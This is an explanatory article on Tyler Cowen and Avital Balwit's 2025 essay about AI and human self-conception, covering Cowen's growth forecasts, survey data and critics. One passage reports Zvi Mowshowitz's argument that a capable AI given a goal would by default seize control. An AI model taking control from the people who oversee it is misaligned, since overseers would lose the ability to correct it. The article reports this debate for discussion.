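# Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit's 2025 essay "AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?"

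## The essay, its authors and its argument

"AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?" is an essay of about 4,000 words by the economist Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit, chief of staff to the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The Free Press, an American news and opinion site, published it on 12 May 2025. Cowen and Balwit argue that machines that can match or exceed human minds will unsettle how people see their work, their standing and themselves, but that people can still live very well if they adapt.

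In *Today at 4 p.m.*, Bari Weiss (2025), the site's founder and its editor at the time, called the essay the most important one the site had run on the AI revolution. She described its subject as "the most profound identity crisis humanity has ever faced", and she hosted both authors in a livestream for subscribers the day after publication. The essay is paywalled, but two personal passages, one by each author, are public because Cowen copied them into *How will AI change what it means to be human?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he co-writes. The joint parts of the argument are public only in short quotations and the publisher's outline.

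### The authors and their interests

Cowen was 63 and had tenure at George Mason University, a state university in Virginia. He wrote a column for The Free Press and had earlier written for Bloomberg and The New York Times. According to Athenaeum Review, he also founded Emergent Ventures, which gives grants and fellowships to people with ambitious social projects.

Balwit worked directly for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a course page at Aalborg University lists her as a Rhodes Scholar. Anthropic makes Claude, the chatbot that appears throughout her passage, so she had a professional interest in how readers think about such systems. Cowen told readers of Marginal Revolution that Balwit's views were not the company's, but she still had that interest. Her forecast that the models' writing will overtake hers is also a forecast that her employer's product will improve. Her job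 did put her in a good position to watch each new model arrive.

Claude is a chatbot built on a large language model. Engineers train the model on enormous amounts of text until it can continue a passage plausibly, then train it further to follow instructions. In May 2025 a user could paste in documents, ask for a memo in a certain tone and get a usable draft in a minute or two. Users could also ask for help with code, a tax question or a quarrel with a landlord. Claude's answers sometimes contained confidently stated falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

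These systems had improved over the previous year. In *My last three years of work*, an earlier essay now titled "My Last Five Years of Work", Balwit (2024) wrote that the models of that spring could write cogently on many topics and produce passable summaries, but could not yet write long stretches of code or do more than fairly basic math on their own.

### How the argument runs

The argument starts from a forecast about machines. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though Cowen doubts that the concept is well defined. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* retells the usual story, in which AGI is a brief stage on the way to superintelligence, AI that exceeds human capability.

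Cowen and Balwit are writing about that later stage. Lee Rainie, who directs a research center on the digital future, quotes them in *The mixed impact AI systems will have on the essence of being human* (2025). They ask what it means to be human "in an age of superintelligent machines", what is special about human minds, and what is left for humans to do.

Their concern is with human self-conception: what people believe makes humans, and themselves, distinctive and valuable. Put in order, and more baldly than the authors put it, the argument seems to be this:

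1. Machines will match human minds at most intellectual work and then exceed them.
2. People base much of their sense of being special on that work. Individuals base it on particular skills, and the species on its intelligence.
3. When machines do the work better, people will therefore face a crisis about who they are and what they are for.
4. The same machines can also make human life far better than it has ever been.
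5. People should therefore start adapting now.

The forecast, the crisis and the hope of flourishing all come from the joint essay, judging by how The Free Press presented it. In the public passages, neither author spells out the premise about where people get their sense of being special. It is reconstructed here because the crisis does not follow from the forecast without it.

Balwit supports the forecast with her own experience at work and her confidence that the quality of the models' work will soon pass that of hers. Cowen adds only that dismissing AI because it hallucinates is "the fool's trap of 2025". The reasons are in Balwit's essay of the year before, which argued that models improve predictably with better algorithms, more data and more computing power, and that laboratories were adding to all of these. She warned against reading a quiet spell as a plateau, because training a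 new model takes months. She compared it to baking a cake, where the next one is in the oven even when nothing seems to be happening. Her argument relies on a trend, which she said would last until the inputs ran out.

The inference from machine ability to a crisis of identity is harder to support. Rainie mentions research by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford, who found that people who read about advances in AI became more likely to treat distinctively human attributes, such as having a sense of humor, being moral, feeling love and having relationships, as essential to human nature. If people generally react this way, they shift their idea of what is special about humans toward whatever machines have not yet taken over, and "crisis" may be too strong a word. A defender of the essay could answer that the number of such attributes is limited, and Balwit's own passage describes a machine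 turning up in her relationship.

The public mostly hears the case for optimism as a promise rather than an argument. The Free Press ran Weiss's announcement under a line saying that AI can usher in an unprecedented age of flourishing. Balwit came closer to an argument in 2024, when she said that if AI systems become able to do everything people do, they should also be able to help with the problems they cause, including the loss of purpose. She admitted that this might sound self-serving or wishful.

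The argument has a weakness, which Balwit came close to identifying herself. She cited the Culture, the society in Iain Banks's science fiction novels where machines meet every material need. Its citizens have one desire that abundance cannot satisfy, which is not to feel useless, so they do good works among less advanced civilizations. Balwit then wondered whether humans would take up such a mission once machines could do that better too. A clever AI adviser can help someone find a purpose, but it is less clear whether it can help them feel needed when it would do the work better itself.

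The Free Press' page with the recorded livestream, *How to Prepare for the AI Takeover*, lists among the essay's big ideas how to adapt in practice to machines much smarter than people. The essay's public passages offer guidance through Cowen's example. He asks himself every day how to remain relevant, and he is amazed that so many people do not.

### The two personal passages

Balwit opens with the line "I was Claude pre-Claude." She used to pride herself on writing memos, strategy documents and talking points at 2,000 words an hour, a skill she now calls obsolete. She still thinks she writes better than the models, but they write faster. When she uses Claude for a task at work, she is impressed by the product and humbled by how easily it does what used to make her feel "uniquely valuable".

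Balwit then turns to her life at home. She says her partner's brilliance is a large part of why they are together, yet when she has a hard question she sometimes wonders whether to ask her partner or Claude, and sometimes picks Claude. She finds this eerie and uncomfortable, though she does not describe loving her partner any less or treating Claude as company. The value in doubt here is her partner's, not her own as it was at work, because Claude is now doing what her partner is good at. The essay does not include the partner's view.

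Cowen's passage is shorter and drier. At 63 and with tenure, he is not worried about his own future, but he asks how to avoid becoming someone who lives off "the slow decay of a system that cannot last", by which he presumably means the university. Tenure protects his salary from that decay, so his worry must be about whether he will still deserve it. He gives no argument in the passage for his claim that the system cannot last.

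Neither Cowen nor Balwit has lost work or income, so the passages are useful evidence of the discomfort people can feel without money trouble. But they are reports from two people with unusual jobs, and Balwit helps run a company that builds AI. A call center worker or a translator might feel quite differently, and would probably worry first about paying the rent.

### Three claims inside the argument

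Machines could outperform people without people losing income or status, and people could lose income or status without losing their sense of worth. These three outcomes are easily confused.

A person can be outperformed by machines without losing income. Balwit treated this most carefully in her 2024 essay. She argued that what matters for a job is how AI compares with the person who would otherwise do the task. She considered it irrelevant whether AI can write an award-winning book, since most people cannot do so either. By that standard, displacement comes earlier than skeptics expect. She expected AI to excel first at anything a remote worker can do.

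She also listed the exceptions. Electricians, gardeners and hair stylists would keep working for longer because robotics lags behind. Regulation would keep humans in medicine and the civil service. Counselors, preschool teachers and priests would keep their work because clients want a person, even where a machine does the job as well or better.

A person can also lose status, or standing in the eyes of others, without losing income. Balwit kept her salary but lost an advantage over other writers, because everyone around her could now produce 2,000 words in minutes and the slow writers gained on her. When anyone can use such a tool, people who were ahead lose standing and people who were behind gain some of it. In the public passages, Cowen and Balwit, who had both been ahead, describe only the loss.

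The co-authors do not seem to agree about jobs. Balwit wrote in 2024 that the technology seemed likely, if it arrived, to end employment as she knew it. Two years later, Cowen said in New York that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs (Fortune, 2026). The joint essay's central claim can hold despite this disagreement because it does not depend on anyone being out of work.

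Writers on the subject use "transformative AI" for AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and economists tend to measure such a change by growth in output. The examples in Balwit and Cowen's essay concern work and daily life, and a reader could accept them and still expect ordinary economic growth.

The claim about worth is psychological, and the public passages support it with testimony but no general argument. It needs an explanation of why being outperformed should hurt, since people are outperformed all the time. Balwit wrote in 2024 that she dances ballet because moving that way gives her joy, though she knows her chance of becoming a prima ballerina is long past. Writing fast was apparently different because she had judged her worth to other people by it. If so, the crisis should be hardest on people who built their self-respect on being unusually good at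 some kind of thinking, a group that includes most people who write essays about AI but not everyone.

Moving from Balwit's personal loss to a loss for all humans requires a separate argument, because a person can feel either one without the other. Balwit took pride in being faster than other people. Losing that is a private matter, and a gifted new colleague could have caused it. The question of what is special about human minds concerns everyone, including people who never felt special for their thinking.

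### Balwit's earlier essay

Balwit had already written an essay on a related question. Palladium, a magazine about governance and the future, published it on 17 May 2024 and now lists it as *My Last Five Years of Work* (2024), with the question "Can we be happy without work?" The first version gave a shorter timeline. In its opening, which Fortune (2024) quoted that June, Balwit, then 25, wrote that the next three years might be the last few that she worked. Like the essay she later wrote with Cowen, it included a note that she was writing in a personal capacity.

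Balwit set aside the question of income by assuming that a universal basic income or other transfers would cover people's needs. She conceded that this might feel like cheating, and asked only whether people could be as happy without work as they are now. She granted that unemployed people are on the whole sadder, sicker and more anxious, but suspected that much of this comes from lost money and shame, and that both would fade if nearly everyone stopped working at the same time and received the transfers.

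The studies she collected give that suspicion modest support. Scott Schieman, Quan Mai and Ryu Won Kang studied Canadians whose employers laid them off temporarily early in the pandemic. In April 2020 these workers reported less distress than people who had kept their jobs, and many described a forced vacation. The difference had disappeared by May, and their stress later rose. Because they had a short break with government support, their experience is weak evidence of how people would respond to never being needed again.

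Jennie Brand, Becca Levy and William Gallo compared older Americans who lost their jobs in individual layoffs with those whose whole plant closed. Depression rose in both groups. Men did worse after a layoff, which fits the idea that the harm comes from being singled out. Women did worse after a closure, and Balwit acknowledged that the researchers had no great explanation for this.

A study of the collapse of Spain's construction industry, which put people out of work regardless of their health, counts against her hopes. It found that unemployment raised the likelihood of reporting poor health by about 15% and of reporting a mental disorder by about a third, though those workers had also lost their wages. Research on retirement is mixed. An American study found that mental health declined by 6–9%, while a French study of about 15,000 people found less fatigue and fewer depressive symptoms.

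Balwit put more weight on how people use their time. She cited research by Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield, who found that well-being rises with free time up to a point and then falls, but that people reported no such limit for time spent socially or productively. She also gave the examples of the landed gentry, who filled their days with balls, hunting and letters and seem to have been fine, and an AI researcher who was practicing for the future by taking up surfing and jiu-jitsu, despite not being very good at either.

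All this evidence concerns people without jobs, while the 2025 essay describes unease in people who still have them. Balwit argued in 2024 that shame would fade once everyone was in the same position, but that remedy does not suit this unease well, because nobody had shamed her over her writing speed. She had compared herself with a machine, and it does not help much that her colleagues would also be slower than it.

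The passage about her partner is even harder to reconcile with her earlier writing. In 2024 she gave what she called a relational reason for doing things that others do better: a trained therapist might counsel her friends more skillfully, but there was value in her doing it. A year later she sometimes took a hard question to Claude when someone she loved could have answered it. The two may be compatible, since comforting a friend is an act of friendship, while someone asking a hard question may only want a good answer. She does not say what kind of questions they were.

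## What Cowen said about AI before and after the essay

By May 2025 Cowen had been writing about intelligent machines for at least twelve years. Whether he expected transformative AI before about 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, depends on whether "transformative" refers to economic growth or to work and daily life.

### Stagnation and the machines that would end it

In 2011, according to Penguin Random House's page for *The Great Stagnation*, Cowen argued that the American economy had lived since the seventeenth century on the low-hanging fruit of free land, immigrant labor and powerful new technologies. Over the previous forty years that fruit had begun to run out, and Americans had reached a technological plateau without admitting it. He thought the country could grow again and called for more respect for scientific innovation.

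Two years later, in the first chapter of *Average Is Over* (2013), which Barnes & Noble reproduces, Cowen wrote that technologies already emerging were likely to end the stagnation. He singled out "mechanized intelligence", which he defined broadly to include software, smartphones and better hardware. He did not much care whether anyone called it AI. He expected good wages for workers whose skills complemented the computer, but not for those who competed with it.

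The Daily Beast's *Welcome to Tyler Cowen's Future of Genius Machines* reports his forecast that between 10% and 15% of Americans would be extremely wealthy, while most of the rest would see their wages stagnate or fall but have plenty of cheap entertainment and education. Cowen also expected machines to become "formidable researchers in their own right" one day soon, in a passage quoted on the blog New Savanna (2022). The blogger thought he generalized too readily from freestyle chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. The objection was shrewd, because the optimistic half of the book's forecast requires people to keep adding something to the machines' work, and Cowen has since stopped assuming that they will in his own profession.

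By May 2021, Cowen thought the stagnation was ending. The summary of his TED interview, *The end of our 50-year stagnation* (2021), credits breakthroughs in science and medicine and does not mention AI.

### The turn in 2023

Cowen says he changed his mind when he first used GPT-4, before its public release. In Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, a podcast interview from around mid-2026, he recalled deciding within two or three minutes that "it's here" and planning the same day what to do about it. He added that *Average Is Over* had more or less predicted the AI revolution, which then came perhaps five years early. This slightly overstates what the book predicted, since its opening examples were Siri, driverless cars and software that wrote up baseball games, and Cowen wrote that such programs would not soon reach the frontier of creative journalism.

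His fullest statement from that time is a March 2023 Marginal Revolution post on existential risk and what he called the inevitable turn in human history. The Free Press reprinted it that spring as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen (2023) argued that nearly all living Americans had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with relative physical safety and no truly radical technological change, and that AI would bring such change. He expected the return to "moving" history to panic many people and disorient the rest, and to upset the chattering classes most of all. He thought the good would considerably outweigh the bad.

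Cowen had already made much of the essay's psychological argument in 2023, when he wrote that most people could not truly imagine living through such change and did not know how to respond to it. The essay added a more specific reason for distress, which is that machines do well what people are proud of doing.

Cowen wrote the post mainly to answer people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. He recommended "radical agnosticism". He argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press would do, so every specific long-range scenario is unlikely, including the catastrophic ones. In his view, people who keep arguing about these scenarios convince themselves that the future is more predictable than it is.

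Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, replied to Cowen line by line in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* (2023). He agreed that AI would upset many lives and that nobody was going to stop the next models. He was less sure that recent decades had been so quiet, having lived through the arrival of the internet and the pandemic. He mainly objected to the conclusion Cowen drew from uncertainty, arguing that many different futures lead to catastrophe, not just one narrow scenario, because something smarter and faster than people, able to copy itself and given a goal, will by default take control.

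Mowshowitz's argument is logically stronger than Cowen's. When there are many possible bad outcomes, at least one can be likely to happen even if each is unlikely, so pointing out that each is improbable is not enough to dismiss the danger. Mowshowitz could still be wrong that control passes to the machines by default, but Cowen did not address that claim in his post.

Cowen's view on this has changed little. In September 2026 he was challenging people who worry about AI risk to make forecasts that an investor could use. Yglesias (2026) replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that such people had mostly given him bullish advice, such as to buy Nvidia stock. People who fear extinction and people who expect paradise both expect AI to become very powerful, which is mainly what matters to an investor.

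### The claim that o3 was AGI

On 16 April 2025, less than four weeks before the essay came out, OpenAI released a model called o3. Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously." He invited readers to ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks and said he knew AGI when he saw it. He also wrote that AGI was "not much of a social event per se", that people would take a long time to learn to use it properly, and that he did not expect securities prices to move much.

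Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wrote a scathing response, *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*. He complained that Cowen had ignored every existing definition of AGI and had not explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models did not. Marcus cited a test by Colin Fraser in which o3 correctly added pairs of fairly large whole numbers only about 87% of the time, and examples collected by the research company Transluce of o3 making things up. Such failures count against o3 under the usual definition of AGI.

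Cowen's follow-up note, which New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) quotes, conceded some of this. He did not mind if others declined to call o3 AGI, and he agreed that fairly simple questions could trip it up. But on a vast array of topics, he said, "it wipes the floor with the humans." Cowen was judging the model by how often it beat people, and Marcus by whether it still failed where people succeed. Marcus was right that Cowen had given no definition, and Cowen later moved in his direction on this one point. Speaking at Google DeepMind in July 2026 (*Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, 2026), Cowen said he had doubts about the concept of AGI because he thinks of powerful AI as a continuum, not a discrete point, which makes it hard to name a day when AGI arrives. He also told the audience that he was not "a Gary Marcus sort of denialist".

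Marcus had respected Cowen when they talked in 2021, but thought Cowen's writing on AI had become one-sided around the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Cowen dates the change to roughly the same time, though he considers it an awakening and Marcus considers it a decline.

### Half a percentage point

Cowen is enthusiastic about AI but expects it to raise economic growth only modestly. In 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would add about half a percentage point a year. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, repeated the figure and called it "very much a guess". In May 2026, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reported that Cowen still expected American growth to rise from 2% to 2.5%, while some people in Silicon Valley expect 20% or 40%.

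An economy growing at 2% a year multiplies its output by about 1.81 over 30 years (1.02³⁰). At 2.5% the multiple is about 2.10 (1.025³⁰), which makes the economy about 16% larger than it would be at 2%. At 20% the multiple would be about 237.

An economy 16% larger would be a real gain, and Cowen says it could be enough to make the American national debt manageable. But an economy growing at 2% would need only about seven more years to reach the same size. So compounding cannot have been the whole reason he told Patel that half a point of extra annual growth would "transform the entire world" over 30 or 40 years.

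The other reason is that GDP measures new things badly. Cowen told Sana that a cure for pancreatic cancer would lower the price of being cured from infinity to some finite sum, and that statisticians have no good way to turn that into a growth rate. He expects each year to feel fairly normal but the world to look completely different after thirty years, as it did between 1895 and 1925. He also reminded Patel that growth during the Industrial Revolution was typically about 1.5% a year. If he is right, AI could transform work and daily life without the growth figures showing it, so those figures cannot do much to confirm or refute his larger claim.

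The forecast depends on adoption bottlenecks, which are the human, legal and institutional delays between what AI can do and what people use it for. Cowen's standard example is medicine. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, progress is limited by how fast regulators can approve them. He generalizes this with the O-ring model, in which the worst performer in a process determines the productivity of the whole. Once the AI is excellent, the worst performer is the person working with it, so improving the AI further achieves little.

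He also relies on what economists call cost disease. When some industries become much more productive, their products get cheaper, and the industries that have not improved take up a growing share of spending. He expects government, higher education, health care and nonprofits to adopt AI slowly, and estimates that they already account for 40% to 50% of the American economy. He had made a similar point in *Average Is Over*, where he described an economy split between dynamic and stagnant sectors and observed that air travel was no faster than in 1970.

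Slow sectors alone cannot explain a forecast as low as 2.5%. If half the economy grew at 20% and the other half at 2%, total growth in the first year would be 11%. Cowen has to believe that AI will add only about one point to annual growth even in the half that responds to it. He believes something like this. He told Sana that most parts of the economy have bottlenecks, with coding the obvious exception, and that the information technology boom of the late 1990s raised productivity growth by about half a point.

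His interviewers pressed him on this. Patel suggested that AI could supply every barbershop with a thousand times as many workers, and pointed out that China had grown by 10% a year for decades. Cowen answered that shortages of other things, such as energy, would then limit growth more, and that China had started from about $200 a head. Joel Hellermark, Sana's founder, asked what happens when AI agents do a whole job and no person remains to slow it down. This question is harder to answer because the O-ring argument applies only where people are still part of the process. Cowen granted that call centers would be much more fully automated within ten years, but said they were a small part of the economy and that most of it would keep people involved for another 20 or 30 years. His forecast therefore depends more on how long laws, customers and employers require human involvement than on what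 AI can do.

Some evidence so far supports Cowen. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. But Cowen's number is near the bottom of the range economists now consider. In September 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), described a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, and an extreme one in which growth reaches 15% a year. It is also odd that Cowen forecasts growth to the nearest half point, decades ahead, when he wrote in 2023 that nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of radical technologies.

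### Status, intellectuals and the future of economics

Work and status can change a great deal while GDP changes little. An employee who used to spend four hours on a memo and now spends ten minutes may spend the saved time on leisure, which GDP does not count. Status is relative, so people can rise or fall in status without any economic growth.

Cowen thinks the people at the top are about to lose status. In the New York keynote where he ruled out mass unemployment, he said the likely losers were lawyers, consultants and finance partners who had succeeded by collecting credentials and following the rules. In the Sana interview, he imagined such people earning $350,000 at an energy company in Houston instead of the $2 million they might have made in Manhattan. He said this would not be a humanitarian disaster, but he thought they would hate it. Lichtenberg reports that Cowen believes people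 who lose status suffer more than those who gain it benefit in enjoyment.

This reverses much of his 2013 forecast. *Average Is Over* warned that people in the middle and at the bottom were in danger, and noted that the top earners, who often had advanced degrees, were pulling ahead. By 2026 he expected a large part of the credentialed elite to fall, and many poor people to do much better because they would have cheap or free access to intelligence. He still expected the winners to be people who work well with machines, but the machines had become good at different things.

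Cowen expects his own profession to lose out to AI too. In March 2026 he published *The Marginal Revolution*, a monograph of about 40,000 words. He said on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2026), that he wrote it without any help from AI. In the monograph, Cowen (2026) predicted that marginalism could be a historical curiosity in less than 20 years. Marginalism is the idea that people decide by weighing the value of a little more of something, and modern economics grew out of it. He expects machine learning to displace the kind of intuition that an economist can hold in their head and explain to an outsider.

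His main example is finance. The classic model of asset prices assumed that each extra dollar matters less to an investor than the one before, so investors dislike risk and demand higher returns from stocks that rise and fall with the market. The model was elegant, but in 1992 Eugene Fama and Kenneth French showed that it explained little about actual returns. A 2024 working paper by Antoine Didisheim and colleagues let a machine search for patterns instead. Their largest model has 360,000 factors, too many for anyone to have an intuition about, and its pricing errors are 54.8% smaller than those of a well-known six-factor model. Cowen ends by wondering whether economists' intuitions were ever very strong, or whether they served as "a kind of cope and also security blanket".

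New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) objected that a system can predict language or prices without helping anyone understand them, and that Cowen seemed to have given up on understanding. I think the criticism is fair for language models, since Cowen describes them as a new way of understanding language even though their workings remain obscure. On economics, he sounds more rueful than triumphant. The chapter reads like the identity crisis described in the essay, applied to his own profession.

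In his talk at DeepMind, Cowen extended this to intellectuals in general. He predicted that the return to being an intellectual would fall, that universities would lose status, and that there would be fewer people like himself, because AI systems are better at knowing things. He wanted to say that the world ought to value what he does, but wondered whether that was only his "greedy, selfish little intuition". He has acted on the forecast by moving two-thirds of his working effort from writing to talks, podcasts and mentoring, and he says this is going very well. People without his audience may experience the change differently.

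### What changed, and what a joint essay can show

A decade before GPT-4, Cowen already expected machine intelligence to remake work. Around 2023, he came to believe that the change had arrived and would affect people like himself. But he has never forecast a transformation in economic growth.

The essay alone would be weak evidence for these conclusions. Cowen signed all of it and presumably accepts its claims, but co-authors often settle on an emphasis that neither would choose alone. The essay is about superintelligent machines, but in his own work Cowen usually stresses that extra intelligence achieves little. He told Patel that the returns to IQ in wages are "amazingly low", and he doubts that even a very clever AI could unify physics without new experimental data. Balwit's 2024 essay, in which she reasoned from steadily improving models to the end of her own working life, is closer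 in tone to the joint essay. But Cowen wrote about disorientation on his own in 2023 and spoke about it in 2026, so that theme can safely be counted as his.

### Too much meaning

The DeepMind talk seems at first to contradict the essay. Cowen told the philosophers to expect a "surfeit of meaning" for quite a long time. He said people would be too busy rebuilding every human institution to sit around playing the flute or petting sheep, and he called this rebuilding the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken. Some people he knows at Anthropic expect it to take a year or two, and he thinks they are very wrong. Electricity took 40 years to spread properly through the United States. He expects AI to be quicker, but still slow enough to keep people busy and exhausted for the foreseeable future.

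This describes an earlier stage of the same change in what is left for people to do. Cowen expects intense effort first and a "leisure dividend" later, when the examples of the flute and the sheep become relevant again. People would still face the problem of a life without necessary work, but probably not within his lifetime.

Cowen has since revised the essay's view of who suffers, or at least Weiss's description of it as a crisis for humanity. In July 2026 he guessed that about 85% of people would find a life with more charisma and fewer books "pretty awesome", and that academics were the ones who were terrified.

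I am less convinced by some of the meaning he promises. Two of the growth sectors he described are gathering data for AI systems and taking part in experiments, with "humans as guinea pigs". He also expects people to go on debating where political legitimacy lies, even when AI could do it better, because they will refuse to hand the debate over. Such work could keep people busy and paid, but it might not make them feel needed, which is the difficulty Balwit ran into in 2024 with the Culture.

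## How readers responded and what they disputed

The strongest praise for the essay came from its publisher, The Free Press. Weiss told readers that it explained how people could "survive the coming maelstrom". She had an obvious interest in calling it important, since the site kept the recording of her livestream for paying subscribers. Two subscribers' comments under the recording offer a small sample of the reaction. One guessed that AI meant the end of The Free Press. The other called the conversation excellent but had missed parts of it and wanted a transcript.

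Few people outside the site seem to have responded to the essay by name, perhaps because the paywall kept most of them from reading it. Its question attracted wider interest. On 4 June 2025 the technology analyst Azeem Azhar (2025) interviewed Cowen on his podcast in *Tyler Cowen on how AI will reorder economies, schools, and spirituality*. They discussed growth, institutions and jobs, and then whether AI would cause a human identity crisis.

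### Rainie and the surveys

Rainie replied on 16 May 2025, four days after publication. He found the essay fascinating and disputed nothing in it. He mainly pointed out that his center at Elon University had been studying the same questions, and that the experts it consulted had reached a mixed verdict. Rainie (2024) had already reported a prediction by an earlier group of experts that by 2040 people would have to reimagine what it means to be human.

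The 286-page report he recommended, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* (2025), came out on 2 April, before the essay, so the experts in it were not responding to Cowen and Balwit. Between 27 December 2024 and 1 February 2025, the center sent its questions to more than 2,000 people and encouraged them to share the link. Of the 301 who responded, 191 wrote out their views, and about 250 to 260 answered each multiple-choice question. The center calls the exercise nonscientific because the sample was not random. The percentages describe the people who chose to answer, most of them in North America, and may not hold for experts in general.

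Half of those surveyed expected AI to change the essence of being human over the next decade, about equally for better and for worse. Another 23% expected change mostly for the worse, 16% mostly for the better, and 6% little or none. They agreed more about the size of the change, which 61% thought would be considerable or dramatic.

These answers support the essay's claim that AI will change what it is to be human more than its claim of a crisis. On self-identity, meaning and purpose, 39% of the experts expected more harm than good and 18% expected the reverse. They were more pessimistic about people's confidence in their own abilities, which is closer to what Balwit described at work, with 48% expecting more harm than good and 16% the reverse. About 14% expected little or no change in identity and purpose, and none of the other eleven traits in the survey had a higher share.

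The written answers varied just as much. In the center's *Essays Part I*, the AI researcher Eric Saund predicted abundant opportunities "to suffer crises of purpose and meaning". In *Essays Part I Continued*, an anonymous government analyst thought AI would barely change the experience of being human by 2035, because people would still want relationships and some reward for showing what they can do.

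The general public is more pessimistic than the experts. SSRS's *Public Views on Being Human in 2035* describes a poll of 1,005 American adults, which the firm ran for the Imagining the Digital Future Center from 17 to 20 July 2025 using a probability-based panel. People expected more harm than good on all twelve traits, including curiosity, decision-making and creativity, where the experts had tended to expect more good than harm. The comparison is inexact because the pollsters asked the public about language models, while the experts' question covered AI and related technologies, according to the center's *Public Opinion on Being Human in 2035 Topline* (2025).

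The center's *2026 U.S. Survey* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of American adults thought AI was likely to undermine humans' sense of purpose, agency and thinking. Daily users still said they were satisfied with how useful it was to them. Balwit's mixture of admiration and unease may be fairly common, though someone can expect people in general to lose their purpose without having lost their own.

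### Whether self-conception adapts

Rainie ended his response by citing the "AI Effect", Santoro and Monin's name for their finding that news of AI advances leads people to value distinctively human attributes more. He did not say how large the effect is.

People can revise their idea of human nature in this way and still feel a loss. Balwit could decide that love is the core of being human and still miss being the fastest writer in the office. The revision might even be a sign of distress, since people who feel threatened in one area often insist on their worth in another. Reading about an advance in AI is also a much milder experience than watching Claude do your job. Saund thought people would have to redefine what is special about them, and that many would suffer while doing it.

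Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* argues from a Christian perspective that the mistake comes earlier, in placing humans and AI on the same scale. Anyone who defends human value by output has to defend it again each time the machines improve. This criticism closely fits Balwit's passage, since she had measured herself in words per hour. It also applies to people who fall back on humor or creativity, if they value these as things that humans do better.

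Mowshowitz raised a related problem that May in *AI #117*, though he was answering a different column by Cowen, on students who cheat with AI. He complained that Cowen notices some of what AI will change and then assumes that the process will stop. Elsewhere in the newsletter he wrote that in a world full of capable robots, most people could contribute only the things that others insist on getting from a human, which he calls "human essentialism". If the AI Effect lasts, there may be more demand for such things than he supposes, but people would still be useful in a much narrower way than they are now.

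### What people do with freed time

Another of the center's experts, the consultant Rabia Yasmeen, imagined AI assistants saving everyone six hours of digital chores a day by 2035, with most people spending the time on travel, nature and family. In *Not Letting AI Master Us*, published in The Dispatch on 4 September 2025, Aaron MacLean doubted that people would use the time so well. MacLean hosts the School of War podcast and was a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank.

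MacLean quotes Cowen as saying he spends his "liberated time and energy" reading Trollope and thinking about his next Free Press column. "Good for him!" MacLean writes, adding that readers who look around on public transportation will see people watching short videos.

MacLean does not say where Cowen wrote this line. A plausible source is *Does AI Make Us Stupid?* (Cowen, 2025), a Free Press column of 23 June in which Cowen defended ChatGPT against an MIT paper on how it affects writers' thinking. MacLean never mentions the essay, and nothing connects the line to it, so his article is best read as a reply to Cowen's optimism in general.

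His main worry is about writing. He thinks a person who cannot put an idea in plain language has not really thought it, so students who hand their essays to a machine miss the exercise the essays were meant to provide. He compares this to sending a robot to the gym to lift an athlete's weights. He argues that a free society needs citizens who can reason independently and doubt what they are told. If most people rely on language models to interpret the world, he says, the models' owners will become enormously powerful.

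His evidence is thin, consisting mostly of what he sees on trains, what his friends who teach in colleges tell him, and a recent study he does not name. Short videos were also popular before chatbots were, and he admits that the digital revolution is not the only cause of the decline he describes. He thought at the time that progress in language models was slowing, which now looks wrong, but his argument does not depend on it because ordinary chatbots can write a student's homework.

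MacLean's objection is a problem for the essay because it describes a harm that can occur without a crisis. Balwit learned to write before Claude existed, and being overtaken hurts her because she knows how good she was. A student who never learns to write has no earlier ability to compare with and may feel content. If MacLean is right, distress is a poor measure of what people have lost.

The Dispatch paired MacLean with James Pethokoukis, who argued that every wave of technology has caused moral panics but also expanded human flourishing. Pethokoukis measured flourishing by prosperity, longevity and opportunity, according to the excerpt printed beside MacLean's article. His argument does not fully answer MacLean's objection, because MacLean concedes that the society he fears may be wealthy and powerful. MacLean wants colleges where students write in class, take oral exams and do without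 screens.

### Refusing to adapt, and welcoming the loss

Some conservatives agree with Cowen and Balwit about the size of the change but reject their advice to adapt to it. Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* argues that generative AI has already undermined humans' status as "the distinctive bearers of language", whatever happens to jobs. The writer wants to limit the spread of AI that imitates people and end the pursuit of superintelligence, and compares this to human cloning, which societies restrict severely even though the science is impressive. However, cloning never had customers the way chatbots do, so a limit on chatbots would be much harder to maintain.

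The same article describes a loss that the essay's public passages do not mention. Parents and teachers no longer know what advice to give the young, because they cannot tell whether any of their own experience will still apply. Someone who never took pride in being clever could feel this loss as much as Balwit feels hers.

Religious writers tend to ask instead what people should want. Pope Leo XIV released an encyclical on AI in May 2026, and Noema's *AI's Greatest Gift To Humanity* quotes him asking, "Toward what goal do we wish to orient ourselves?" Adapting well does not answer that question, because people can adapt well to something they should have refused.

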